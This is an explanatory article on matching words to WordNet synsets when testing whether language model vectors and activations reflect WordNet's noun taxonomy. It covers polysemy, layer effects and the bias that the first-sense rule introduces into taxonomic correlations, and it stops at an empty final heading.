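# Ambiguous words and WordNet senses: matching language model activations to the right synset

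## Why does a word not have a single place in WordNet?

WordNet is a lexical database of English that groups words by meaning and arranges the meanings from general to specific. A team at Princeton University under the psychologist George Miller began it in 1985. Its nouns form a large taxonomy in which a dog is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and so on up to "entity". Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no such taxonomy built in. A model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers shaped by training on text. To test whether a taxonomy of concepts has formed in these vectors, researchers often check whether words that are close together in WordNet also have vectors that are close together.

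A model processes written words, while WordNet's hierarchy connects meanings, and a common word usually has several. To look up how far "bank" is from "slope", someone first has to decide which meaning of "bank" to use.

### How WordNet is built

A word form is a word as it appears in text, and a lemma is its dictionary form. For example, "banks" has the lemma "bank", and "sung" has the lemma "sing" (O'Connor, 2017, lecture slides). WordNet lists lemmas and gives each one or more senses, or meanings. Words that share a meaning, such as "taxi" and "cab", form a synset (short for "synonym set"), which comes with a gloss, a short definition written for people. "Bank" belongs to many synsets because it has many meanings. *WordNet Structure* (Bond, 2026) defines a sense as a word paired with a synset, and WordNet's statistics count these pairings as "word-sense pairs".

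Papers usually refer to synsets by their names in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, such as dog.n.01 in NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*. The name consists of a word, a letter for the part of speech (n for noun) and a number for the position of this sense among the word's senses. So plant.n.02 is the second noun sense of "plant", the living organism. The word in the name is only the first word in the synset. The financial institution is the second noun sense of "bank", but its NLTK name is depository_financial_institution.n.01 because that phrase comes first, so someone who scans a list of synset names for "bank" will miss it.

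Hypernym links arrange WordNet's synsets into a hierarchy. A hypernym is a more general concept, as "animal" is for "dog". In *Word Senses and WordNet*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a logical definition, in which sense A falls under sense B if everything that is an A is also a B. The relation is usually transitive, so whatever falls under "dog" also falls under "animal". Hypernym links join synsets rather than words, so a word has as many positions in the hierarchy as it has senses.

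### How many nouns have several senses

Princeton WordNet 3.0 has 117,798 nouns, 82,115 noun synsets and 146,312 noun word-sense pairs, according to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page. Of the nouns, 15,935 (13.5 percent) have more than one sense. Those nouns average 2.79 senses each and account for about 30 percent of the pairs.

Princeton no longer develops WordNet, but a community project, Open English Wordnet, continues it. According to the copy of the project's description at Ecosyste.ms, the 2024 edition has 161,705 words and 120,630 synsets across all parts of speech, slightly more than the 159,015 words and 117,791 synsets in Princeton's version 3.1. The edition of December 31, 2025 moved proper nouns to a separate resource and introduced two downloads, one without names and one with a curated set of them, so anyone reporting a noun count from that edition also needs to say which download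 they used.

The 13.5 percent share understates how often an experiment will involve ambiguous words, mostly because it counts every entry once, including rare ones such as "Tucson" and "Home Loan Bank". Frequent words tend to have more senses than rare ones, a regularity that the linguist George Kingsley Zipf described in the 1940s, and experimenters mostly pick frequent words. One practical reason is that many models assign a single vector only to common words and split rarer ones into pieces. "Horse" has five noun senses in WordNet, "bass" has eight and "bank" has ten.

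The statistics also treat each part of speech separately. "Plow" has a single noun sense in the edition that Bond uses, so it counts as an unambiguous noun, although it is also a verb. A model that reads "plow" without context cannot tell the noun from the verb. The share of words that are ambiguous depends on the vocabulary. Georgiev and Georgiev (2025), in *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking*, cite an estimate that about 44 percent of English words have more than one meaning, compared with 17 percent of the entries in WordNet 3.0 across all parts of speech.

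### The ten places of "bank"

The table follows Open English Wordnet's order for the noun senses of "bank". In WordNet generally, sense order loosely reflects how often each sense appeared in hand-labeled text. The direct hypernyms come from the *bank* entry in HyperDic, an online WordNet browser.

| No. | Meaning | Direct hypernym |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sloping land, especially beside water | slope |
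| 2 | institution that accepts deposits and lends money | financial institution |
| 3 | long ridge or pile, as of earth | ridge |
| 4 | row or tier of similar objects, as of switches | array |
| 5 | stock held in reserve, as in "blood bank" | reserve |
| 6 | funds of a gambling house | funds |
| 7 | slope in the turn of a road | slope |
| 8 | container for keeping money at home | container |
| 9 | building in which banking takes place | depository |
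| 10 | flight maneuver in which an aircraft tips sideways | flight maneuver |

Whether English speakers really keep ten meanings apart here is open to doubt, but these are the places WordNet offers. Senses 1 and 7 are neighbors under "slope". Most of the others are far apart, and the two that come to mind first are a good example. From the sloping land, the hypernym links lead upward like this:

sloping land → slope → geological formation → object → physical entity → entity

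From the institution they run:

bank (institution) → financial institution → institution → organization → social group → group → abstraction → entity

HyperDic's *geological formation* shows the step from "geological formation" to "object", and a course page from the University of Arizona shows the top of the hierarchy, where "object" and "group" are both within two links of "entity". The first chain has five links and the second has seven. They meet only at "entity", the root, so a river bank and a savings bank share no ancestor in the hierarchy except the one that all nouns share.

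The tree distance between two synsets is the number of hypernym links on the shortest path between them. This path normally goes up from each synset to a hypernym they share, so the tree distance between these two senses of "bank" is 5 + 7 = 12.

### Unrelated meanings and related ones

River banks and savings banks are a case of homonymy, in which unrelated meanings share a form. A bank as an institution and a bank as a building are related meanings, and the same kind of relation recurs across many words. Jurafsky and Martin point out that "school", "university" and "hospital" also name both an organization and the building it occupies, that an author's name can stand for the author's works, and that "plum" can mean the tree or the fruit. They call this structured polysemy. It is also commonly called regular polysemy, the term used from here on. Animals and their meat are another standard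 case. "Bass" has both kinds of ambiguity, since the fish and the musical range are homonyms, while the fish and its flesh are an instance of regular polysemy.

Related senses of a word are often far apart in WordNet, and unrelated senses can be closer together. The hypernyms of the bank building lead through "depository", "facility", "artifact" and "whole" to "object", and from there to the root. The building is 14 links from the institution that owns it, because WordNet classes an organization as an abstraction and a building as a physical thing, but only 8 links from the sloping land. Jurafsky and Martin print hypernym chains for two musical senses of "bass" that show a similar pattern. The singer with the lowest voice and the instrument with the lowest range are plainly related, but their chains meet only at "whole", and the shortest path between them is 13 links.

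So choosing among related senses can move a word as far across the hierarchy as choosing among unrelated ones. The two kinds of ambiguity may still affect a model's vector differently, since related senses tend to appear in similar texts.

### The basic experiment

Most tests of a model against WordNet have the same skeleton.

1. Choose a list of words, normally nouns that WordNet contains.
2. Take a vector for each word from the model. This can be a static vector, which is the same wherever the word appears, or a contextual activation, which the model computes at some layer while reading a particular text.
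3. Choose a synset for each word.
4. For every pair of words, compute one distance between the two vectors and one tree distance between the two synsets. A list of *n* words gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 words give 4,950. A common choice for the vectors is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.
5. Correlate the two sets of distances. The result, here called the taxonomic correlation, runs from −1 to 1. A high value means that words far apart in WordNet also tend to have vectors far apart.

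Tree distance in WordNet is a reasonable basis for comparison. Georgiev and Georgiev tested several path-based measures on 65 noun pairs that people had rated for similarity, and found an average correlation of 0.82 with the ratings. The set is small, but the result shows that path lengths in WordNet partly reflect what people mean by similarity.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. It doesn't involve the model, and the same vectors can be paired with many different choices of synset. The example below uses "bank", "slope" and "credit union" to show the effect this choice can have. WordNet includes phrases as well as single words, and it puts "credit union" directly under the institution sense of "bank". "Slope" always means an elevated landform here. The tree distances come from WordNet, but the model distances are invented.

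| Pair | Model distance (invented) | Tree distance if "bank" is the sloping land | Tree distance if "bank" is the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank – slope | 0.6 | 1 | 11 |
| bank – credit union | 0.3 | 13 | 1 |
| slope – credit union | 0.8 | 12 | 12 |

With the institution synset, the tree distances and the model distances put the pairs in the same order, so Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order, is 1. With the sloping land synset, the correlation is −0.5, even though the model hasn't changed. A real test has many more pairs, so no single word could change the correlation this much. But choosing a different synset for one word in a list of 100 can still change up to 99 tree distances, while every model distance stays the same.

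Because the test uses pairs of words, ambiguity affects a larger share of pairs than of words. If 13.5 percent of the words on a list have several senses, about a quarter of the pairs contain at least one such word, and if 44 percent do, more than two-thirds of the pairs contain one. These shares come from arithmetic alone and are upper limits on how many pairs the choice of sense could affect. The actual number, and the direction of the effect, depend on the words and on the rule for choosing a sense.

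A sense mapping is a rule that assigns each word, or each occurrence of a word, to one or more synsets. A write-up can state it in a single sentence. In slides for a course on language processing, Hockenmaier notes that words may have several senses and assumes that two words are as similar as their two most similar senses, before defining similarity between two synsets by the length of the path between them. Georgiev and Georgiev include the rule in their distance formula. They attach each word to all its synsets and take the shortest path between the two words, which is equivalent to Hockenmaier's assumption. They argue that picking a sense for each word beforehand would introduce interpretation before the analysis starts.

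That is a fair argument for their purpose, but taking the shortest path still means choosing a sense. Within the same test, "bank" is treated as land when paired with "slope" and as an institution when paired with "credit union". According to lecture slides from Texas A&M University, "Similarity is properly a relation between senses". Any tree distance between two *words* therefore depends on a mapping from words to senses, even if the write-up doesn't mention one.

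### Synsets with more than one parent

Even a single synset can have more than one place in WordNet, because some synsets have several hypernyms. In NLTK's example, dog.n.01 falls under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Georgiev and Georgiev count 84,505 hypernym links among the 82,192 noun synsets of WordNet 3.1. A tree of that size would have 82,191 links, one for every synset except the root, so 2,314 links are extra and at most 2.8 percent of noun synsets have more than one parent. But every synset below one of these also has more than one route to the root, including every breed of dog, since they are all below dog.n.01.

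The extra links also make "shortest path" ambiguous. Georgiev and Georgiev give the example of "workspace" and "yellow", each of which has one sense. The path through their lowest shared hypernym, which is the root, has 14 links, but the shortest path that can go up and down freely has 12.

Researchers who want a tree have to keep only one parent per synset, and their choice can change the distance between two synsets. If they keep "canine" as the parent of "dog", the closest shared ancestor of "dog" and "cat" is "carnivore", and the two are 4 links apart. If they keep "domestic animal" instead, the closest shared ancestor is "animal", and the distance is 9 links.

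## Which meaning does a word's vector carry?

A sense mapping suits the test if it picks the meaning that the word's vector mostly reflects. If the vector for "bank" mostly reflects the financial meaning and the mapping picks the synset for sloping land, the test compares a vector for one meaning with a synset for another. Which meaning a static vector reflects depends mainly on how often each sense occurred in the training text. For a contextual activation, it also depends on the surrounding words and the layer.

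### One static vector for all senses

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in its embedding matrix. The lookup depends only on the token. *ICA Lens* (2026) illustrates this with a short text in which "bank" occurs four times, twice meaning the institution and twice meaning the river's edge. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, all four occurrences start with the same vector. The unembedding matrix, which a model uses to score candidates for the next token, also has one vector per token.

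When a word is split into several tokens, a static vector may not cover the whole word. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a study of brain recordings, represents each word by the vector of its last token in the model Llama-3.1-8B. For "corkscrew" that token is "crew", whose vector contains nothing about corks before the first layer.

### "Bank" as a weighted sum

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) worked out what the single vector of a word with several senses should look like. They studied word2vec and GloVe, older methods that learn one vector per word from the words near it.

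Their argument starts from a thought experiment. Suppose someone went through the whole training text and replaced every "bank" with either "bank-institution" or "bank-land", then trained a vector for each. How would the original vector for "bank" relate to these two? Under the paper's model of text, it approaches a weighted sum as the text grows:

*v*(bank) ≈ *α* · *v*(institution) + *β* · *v*(land), with *α* = *f*₁/(*f*₁ + *f*₂) and *β* = *f*₂/(*f*₁ + *f*₂)

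Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of times the two senses occur. The proof starts from the model's assumption that every short stretch of text has a topic vector, and that words whose vectors point in a similar direction are more likely to appear there. This implies that a word's vector is roughly the average of its neighbors' vectors, after a linear transformation that is the same for all words. Some of the stretches that contain "bank" are financial and the others are riverside, so the average for "bank" is a weighted average of the averages for its two senses.

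Suppose "bank" occurs 1,000 times, 800 times as the institution and 200 times as the land, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Assume also that the two sense vectors have equal length and are at right angles. The combined vector has length √(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.82, so its cosine is 0.8/0.82 ≈ 0.97 with the institution vector and 0.2/0.82 ≈ 0.24 with the land vector. The table gives the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) for several invented splits.

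| Institution : land | Distance to the institution vector | Distance to the land vector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 70 : 30 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 80 : 20 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| 95 : 5 | under 0.01 | 0.95 |

Cosine distance exaggerates the imbalance between a word's senses. A sense with 80 percent of the uses almost fully determines the vector's direction, so a mapping to that sense fits well and a mapping to the other fits poorly. When the uses are evenly split, neither synset fits well.

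Related senses tend to occur in similar texts, so their vectors should be similar too. If the cosine between two sense vectors is 0.6 instead of 0, an even mixture of them is at a cosine distance of only 0.11 from each. This may be true of "bank" the institution and "bank" the building. The word's vector could then match both senses well, although they are far apart in WordNet.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula by creating artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the invented words. With ten such pairs, the cosine between each trained vector and the one the formula predicted averaged about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, enough to replace about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the average was still above 0.7.

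For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. They then measured how close the word's own vector came to some combination of these sense vectors, and found average cosines of 0.72 to 0.76. This supports the idea that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, but it doesn't test the weights, since any weights were allowed.

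The proof doesn't cover the embedding matrix of a modern language model. A model like GPT-2 learns that matrix together with all its later layers, which can use context to distinguish a word's senses. Frequent senses could plausibly dominate in this matrix too, but applying the proof's exact sense weights to it is an extrapolation.

### Which senses can be recovered

A weighted sum may still contain usable information about each of its parts. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) measured how much. They used links in Wikipedia to label nouns and names with 34 broad classes such as food, organization and living thing. "Apple", for example, is both a food and an organization. For each class, they trained a classifier to decide from a word's vector alone whether the word belonged to the class.

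The classifiers recognized frequent senses well, but their success dropped sharply for senses that made up less than 30 percent of a word's uses. The land sense of "bank" in the 80:20 example would be one of these. Another classifier predicted from the vector alone whether a word had one class or several. It was right 81.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for a guess based on the word's frequency.

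The study also suggests that ordinary word vectors retain somewhat more of a word's rare senses than strict frequency weighting would. Because the researchers had labeled text, they could train a separate vector for each class of a word and add these up, either with equal weights or in proportion to frequency. In one comparison, the classes were easiest to recover with equal weights, which gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for ordinary word vectors and 0.76 for frequency weights. But with equal weights, a system that labeled names in sentences mistook "Friday" for a location, because there is a Friday Mountain.

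These results are better evidence of what a vector contains than of how it behaves in a taxonomic test. A trained classifier can detect a component too small to affect the cosine much, but the taxonomic correlation normally uses the cosine. The 34 classes are also very coarse compared with WordNet's 82,000 noun synsets, so a vector can show that "apple" is a food without showing where it belongs among foods.

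### How context changes the vector

After the lookup, a model passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from other positions in the text. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the example of "bank", which starts with the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank" but can then acquire different ones.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, traced part of this process in Pythia, a family of small research models. In two of the models, they found attention heads that focus on the disambiguating word. As these heads focused more on that word during training, the model got better at telling senses apart, and disabling the heads made it worse. Some of the heads were sensitive to the disambiguating word's position, especially in the smallest model, so the same word may help less in some positions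 than in others.

Position also matters because the models behind today's chatbots generally process text from left to right. The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The bank of the river was muddy" and "The bank raised its fees" both begin with "The bank", so the activation at "bank" is the same in every layer. If an experimenter labels one occurrence as land and the other as an institution, two identical vectors get different labels.

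In a model that processes text from left to right, the cue to a word's meaning has to come before the word, as in "Beside the river we sat on the bank". Experimenters can also take the activation from a later token, but it reflects the sentence so far and not just the word. Encoder models such as BERT don't have this limit because they process the whole sentence at once.

### Which layers separate senses in encoder models

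In *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?*, Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli (2025) compared layers using SemCor, a collection of texts that people labeled with WordNet senses. They removed senses with fewer than five examples and words with only one sense. They then averaged each sense's activations over 80 percent of the remaining examples to get its centroid. For each occurrence of a word in the other 20 percent, they checked whether the nearest of that word's centroids belonged to the correct sense. They did not train the models for this task. All the models have 12 layers, and the results are F1 scores out of 100.

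| Model | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (uncased) | 46.7 | 69.2 (layer 10) | 67.9 |
| RoBERTa | 49.1 | 69.7 (layer 10) | 65.6 |
| ELECTRA | 48.2 | 70.2 (layer 9) | 67.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 49.0 | 71.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 55.2 |

DeBERTa-v3 did best, and its middle layers scored about 16 points higher than its output layer. On example sentences from the Oxford Dictionary of English, the gap was about 15 points. The models differ little at their best layers, so the choice of layer matters more than the choice of model for separating senses.

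Even at the best score, a good share of occurrences are closer to the wrong sense, and the similarities behind the scores help explain why. In layer 7 of DeBERTa-v3, two SemCor occurrences of a word had an average cosine of 0.61 when they shared a sense and 0.48 when they didn't. In the output layer, the two averages were almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.79. On the dictionary sentences, the layer 7 averages were 0.69 and 0.18. Teglia and colleagues ruled out the number of senses and their frequencies as explanations for the gap between the two collections. They think the main reason is that dictionary sentences illustrate a sense more clearly than running text does.

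The layer that best separates a word's senses may not be the one that best reflects a taxonomy. Liétard, Denis and Keller (2024), in *To Word Senses and Beyond*, cite an earlier finding that similarity of meaning shows up best in moderately late layers and relatedness in the last ones. "Bank" and "money", for example, are related but not similar. WordNet's hierarchy is based on similarity, which is another reason not to use the last layer by default.

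### Which layers separate senses in left-to-right models

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied three left-to-right models of very different sizes. They put each ambiguous word into two sentences that gave it different meanings and measured the cosine distance between the word's two activations at every layer. In all three models, the distance was largest in the middle layers.

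| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (mean) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (median) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The figures are for homonyms. Words such as "mouse", whose newer meaning grew out of the older one, followed the same pattern.

The models keep the distinction despite the late drop. Their next-token predictions differed most in the late layers. When the researchers copied a late-layer activation from one sentence into the other, about 95 percent of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence it came from. Cosine distance in late layers can therefore understate how well a model separates two senses, and a taxonomic correlation based on cosine could have the same problem.

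The test sentences make the exact numbers hard to interpret, though. For all three models, the study kept the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". Both sentences start with the same four words, so the activations at "pen" must be identical. If the researchers measured there, as their description says, such pairs have a distance of zero. If they measured later, the distances partly reflect "writing" and "pigs". An example from the copying experiment, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", has the same problem.

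The study's control also used sentences that were too similar. In Llama-3.2-3B's middle layers, the median distance was only 0.22 when a word appeared in two orderings of the same sentence, as "cat" does in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These sentences share all their words, while the homonym sentences often share few. A better control would compare two quite different sentences that use "bank" in the same sense.

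Other studies support the broad pattern but don't identify a single best layer. According to Scott and colleagues, a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues found that the best layer for separating homonyms varies by model family. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, and found that these features distinguish senses better from around the sixth layer.

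Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, had more control over the senses because they invented the words. They merged unrelated words such as "structure" and "marmelade" (the paper's spelling) into "structalade", replaced half the occurrences of each with the merged word, and trained small GPT-2 models on the modified text. They then compared a neutral sentence, "This is another structalade, like the other one", with one that ended in "like the other marmelade". In the middle layers, the activation at the end of the sentence, after the cue, moved toward the activation for a sentence about marmalade.

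Merged words with similar meanings, such as "papango" for mango and papaya, showed no such shift. Regneri and colleagues suggest that the two meanings may be too similar for a shift to be visible, or that the model does not have to distinguish them. Either way, a context that separates the main meanings of "bank" may do little to separate closely related senses, even where WordNet gives them different synsets.

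### How much still depends on the word itself

Even in context, a word's vector still partly reflects the word's form. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared SemCor sentence pairs that used the same word with different meanings to pairs that used two synonyms with the same meaning. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more alike for the same word than for the synonyms, the opposite of what we would expect if they mainly reflected meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

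The researchers express this as a ratio. They subtract the similarity of the synonym pairs from that of the same-word pairs, then divide by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. A ratio above zero means the word form affects similarity more than the meaning does. In GPT-2 the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, and it did not reach zero in any model. It fell more steeply in the encoder models BERT and ELECTRA, perhaps because they can also use the words that follow.

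This complicates comparisons with WordNet. Synonyms share a synset, so their tree distance is zero, while the study deliberately chose senses of the same word that WordNet places far apart. The activations reverse this order, placing the different senses closer together than the synonyms. Labeling every occurrence with the correct sense wouldn't fix the mismatch, because it comes from the vectors. The effect may be smaller or larger in other parts of a model, since Ait Hou and Hwa measured units inside each layer and many taxonomic tests use the layer's output. The effect is also fairly concentrated, since removing 20 dimensions, at most 1 percent of the total, reduced the gap between the two kinds of pairs by 37 to 51 percent.

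The influence of the word form doesn't decline evenly with depth. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the input token from its activation. The token was easiest to identify in the earliest layers, harder in the middle, somewhat easier again later, and harder again near the end. The middle layers therefore look like a sensible starting point for tests that depend on a word's sense, but the best layer has to be found for each model.

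### What an isolated word means to a model

Many experiments give the model a bare word, or a neutral sentence that fits any of the word's senses. Without a cue to the sense, the activation can only reflect what was typical of the word in training, even in deeper layers. Regneri and colleagues measured activations for invented homonyms, each made by merging two words. In neutral sentences, the activations leaned toward the more frequent of the two, much as the weighted-sum account predicts for static vectors.

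Models also tend to favor a word's more frequent meanings when they write definitions. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five chat models to define ambiguous English words without context and matched the answers to WordNet senses. When an answer left out some of a word's main meanings, the more frequent ones were more likely to be included. The researchers estimated frequency from WordNet's sense order.

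The wording of a request strongly affected how many meanings a model gave. Models gave several definitions in 90 to 97 percent of answers to the plain question "What is the definition of 'word'?", but in only 9 to 33 percent when asked to explain the word "like I am 5 years old". For example, GPT-4o mini gave several meanings of "bat" when asked the plain question, but only the animal when asked for a simplified answer. A model that gives one definition may therefore still have other senses available.

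Written definitions also don't show directly what the activation at the word contains. Scott and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Capone and colleagues in which models rated the similarity of ambiguous words. The ratings agreed moderately with human judgments but only weakly with the similarities between the models' own vectors. The definitions are therefore indirect evidence that an isolated word's vector represents its frequent senses more strongly. The invented homonyms provide more direct evidence, but from much smaller models.

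Context weakens this preference but doesn't always overcome it. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the best chat models now match specialized systems at identifying senses in context, but that models still often misclassify less common senses.

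## What happens when every word gets its first WordNet sense?

The simplest sense mapping assigns every word to the sense WordNet lists first. This rule takes one line of code, because NLTK returns synsets in WordNet's order, and it gives the same result to anyone using the same version of WordNet. It is also right fairly often. In word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which sense a word has in a given text, Jurafsky and Martin call the most frequent sense a surprisingly strong baseline. Systems often fall back on it when they have too few training examples for a word. In a 2026 benchmark, always choosing the first candidate scored 61.6 percent.

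### Where the order comes from

*A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues, 1993) describes a project to link every content word in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts printed in 1961, to its WordNet sense. The project led to SemCor, which covers 352 of these texts (Sketch Engine, *SemCor*) and has 226,036 hand-tagged words (Jurafsky and Martin). WordNet numbers a word's senses by how often each one occurs in such hand-tagged texts. Princeton last updated the counts in 2001, according to WordNet's *cntlist* manual page.

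That is very little text for ranking so many senses. Even if every tagged word were a noun, there would be only about 1.5 tagged words per noun sense in WordNet. Common senses account for most of the tagged words, and most senses never occur. WordNet's index files record how many of a word's senses have a frequency rank. The order of the remaining senses doesn't reflect frequency, and for a word that never occurs in the tagged texts, that includes the first sense.

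Even where counts exist, chance can decide the order of the senses. Suppose people use one sense of a word 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and the tagged texts contain ten independent occurrences. The rarer sense then has about a 17 percent chance of appearing more often than the common one, and a 20 percent chance of tying with it. Real occurrences are less informative, because a word that appears several times in a text usually keeps the same sense, so one long article about a river could put the land sense of "bank" first.

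According to the manual page, the order of senses should not be treated as an accurate indicator of frequency and is less reliable than in earlier releases. Sense numbers are also specific to a version of WordNet, so a write-up that uses the first-sense rule should name the version. SemCor's original labels, for example, referred to version 1.6, and a program converted them to version 3.0.

### Words with an unexpected first sense

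For some common nouns, the first sense is probably not the one an experimenter has in mind. The table uses the sense order from Open English Wordnet for "bank" and "plant", and from the WordNet 3.0 entry that Jurafsky and Martin print for "bass".

| Word | Noun senses | First sense | Another common sense | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 10 | sloping land | financial institution | 2 |
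| plant | 4 | industrial plant | living organism | 2 |
| bass | 8 | lowest part of the musical range | fish | 8 |

This order is easy to misremember. In an example of a disambiguation algorithm, Jurafsky and Martin number the financial sense of "bank" first and the sloping land second, the reverse of WordNet. For "plant", a set of labeled sentences from the University of Hamburg lists the organism first and the factory second, while Open English Wordnet lists the factory first.

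Giving every word its first sense can greatly affect a taxonomic test. The two main synsets of "plant" are 7 links apart because their closest shared ancestor is "whole". If the word list also contains "animal", "tree" and "factory", the choice between the two synsets changes the tree distances as follows.

| Pair | "Plant" as organism (plant.n.02) | "Plant" as factory (plant.n.01) |
|---|---|---|
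| plant – animal | 2 | 7 |
| plant – tree | 3 | 10 |
| plant – factory | 8 | 1 |

The first-sense rule assigns "plant" its industrial sense, so a model loses credit if its vector for "plant" lies close to "tree" and "animal". But the first sense could be the better choice if the model's training text consisted mostly of reports about power plants and car plants.

### Accuracy on running text is a different question

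Disambiguation benchmarks measure how many individual occurrences of words a rule labels correctly. A static vector combines all of a word's occurrences in the model's training text, so the rule only has to pick the word's most common sense in that text.

The first-sense rule can have very different error rates on running text and on static vectors. Suppose ten words each have their first sense in 70 percent of their uses and one other sense in the rest. The rule mislabels 30 percent of their occurrences in running text. But it picks the better synset for all ten static vectors, because in the weighted-sum calculation for two unrelated senses, a 70:30 split put the word's vector much closer to the frequent sense.

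The opposite can happen when the model's training text differs from the tagged texts. "Mouse" can't refer to a computer device in American texts from 1961, but it often does in web text. For a word like this, the first-sense rule could do well on SemCor and still pick the wrong synset for a modern model's vector.

Contextual activations are closer to the benchmark's situation because each occurrence of a word has its own vector. If a layer separates senses well, every mislabeled occurrence has its vector paired with the wrong synset.

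### How wrong synsets hide a real match

A simple calculation shows how much a faulty mapping could lower the taxonomic correlation. For a random pair of words, let *D* be the distance between their vectors, *T* the tree distance between the correct synsets, and *M* the tree distance between the synsets that the rule picks. The calculation needs two assumptions:

- The rule picks a wrong synset for each word with probability *p*, independently of the other words and of the vectors.
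- If either synset is wrong, *M* is unrelated to *D*, but has the same average and spread as *T*.

Both synsets are correct with probability (1 − *p*)². These pairs contribute to the covariance between *D* and *M* just as they would under a perfect mapping, while the other pairs contribute nothing:

cov(*D*, *M*) = (1 − *p*)² · cov(*D*, *T*)

A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *D* doesn't depend on the mapping, and *M* has the same standard deviation as *T* by assumption. So the correlation shrinks by the same factor:

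*r*(measured) = (1 − *p*)² · *r*(true)

This is the formula for the ordinary Pearson correlation. It also holds for Spearman's rank correlation if the wrong distances have the same full distribution as the correct ones.

| Share of words with a wrong synset (*p*) | Pairs with both synsets correct | Measured correlation if the true one is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 81% | 0.41 |
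| 0.20 | 64% | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 49% | about 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.13 |

The square appears because a pair is usable only if both words have the right synset. If three in ten words are mapped to the wrong synset, half of a real correlation disappears, and a reader could conclude that the model has learned much less of the taxonomy than it has.

*p* depends heavily on the word list. Suppose, for illustration, that the first-sense rule fails for one ambiguous word in three. If 13.5 percent of the words on a list are ambiguous, as among WordNet's nouns overall, *p* is 0.045 and a true correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.46. On a list of common nouns that are all ambiguous, the same correlation falls to 0.22.

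Dividing a measured correlation by (1 − *p*)² gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this requires a good estimate of *p*. A measured correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of 0.31 if *p* is 0.1, and to 0.69 if *p* is 0.4.

### When the formula fails

A wrong synset is often still partly right. In a tree, moving a word from one synset to another changes each of its distances by at most the number of links between the two synsets. Senses 1 and 7 of "bank", the sloping land and the slope in a road, are 2 links apart, so confusing them changes each distance by at most 2. Confusing the sloping land with the financial institution can change a distance by up to 12.

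The measured correlation falls less if the wrong distances still correlate somewhat with the model's distances. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50 and *p* is 0.3, but pairs with a wrong synset still have a correlation of 0.30. If the averages and spreads are unchanged, the measured correlation is 0.49 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.30, or about 0.40, instead of 0.25. How much this helps in practice depends on WordNet's layout, which often puts related senses far apart.

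The loss can also be larger than the formula predicts. If the wrong synsets tend to be farther apart than the correct ones, the tree distances have a wider spread, which lowers the correlation further. When *p* is 0.3 and the two average distances differ by one standard deviation, the correlation is 0.22 instead of 0.25.

A more practical problem is that one wrong synset affects every pair that contains the word, so errors across the 4,950 pairs from a list of 100 words aren't independent and don't average out as well. At *p* = 0.3, the expected number of wrong words is 30, but any number from 21 to 39 would be unsurprising. With 21 wrong words, about 62 percent of the pairs have two correct synsets, and with 39, only 37 percent do. If the formula's other assumption holds, a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.31 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. If errors struck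 each pair independently, the share of correct pairs would normally stay within 1.5 percentage points of 49 percent.

The loss also depends on which words get the wrong synset. Mapping "plant" to the factory lowers the correlation more on a list full of trees and flowers than on a list of tools. On a short list, a wrong synset can even raise the correlation by chance. The formula is therefore best treated as a rough guide to the average loss over many word lists, and a single experiment can deviate from it in either direction.

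### An early test with BERT

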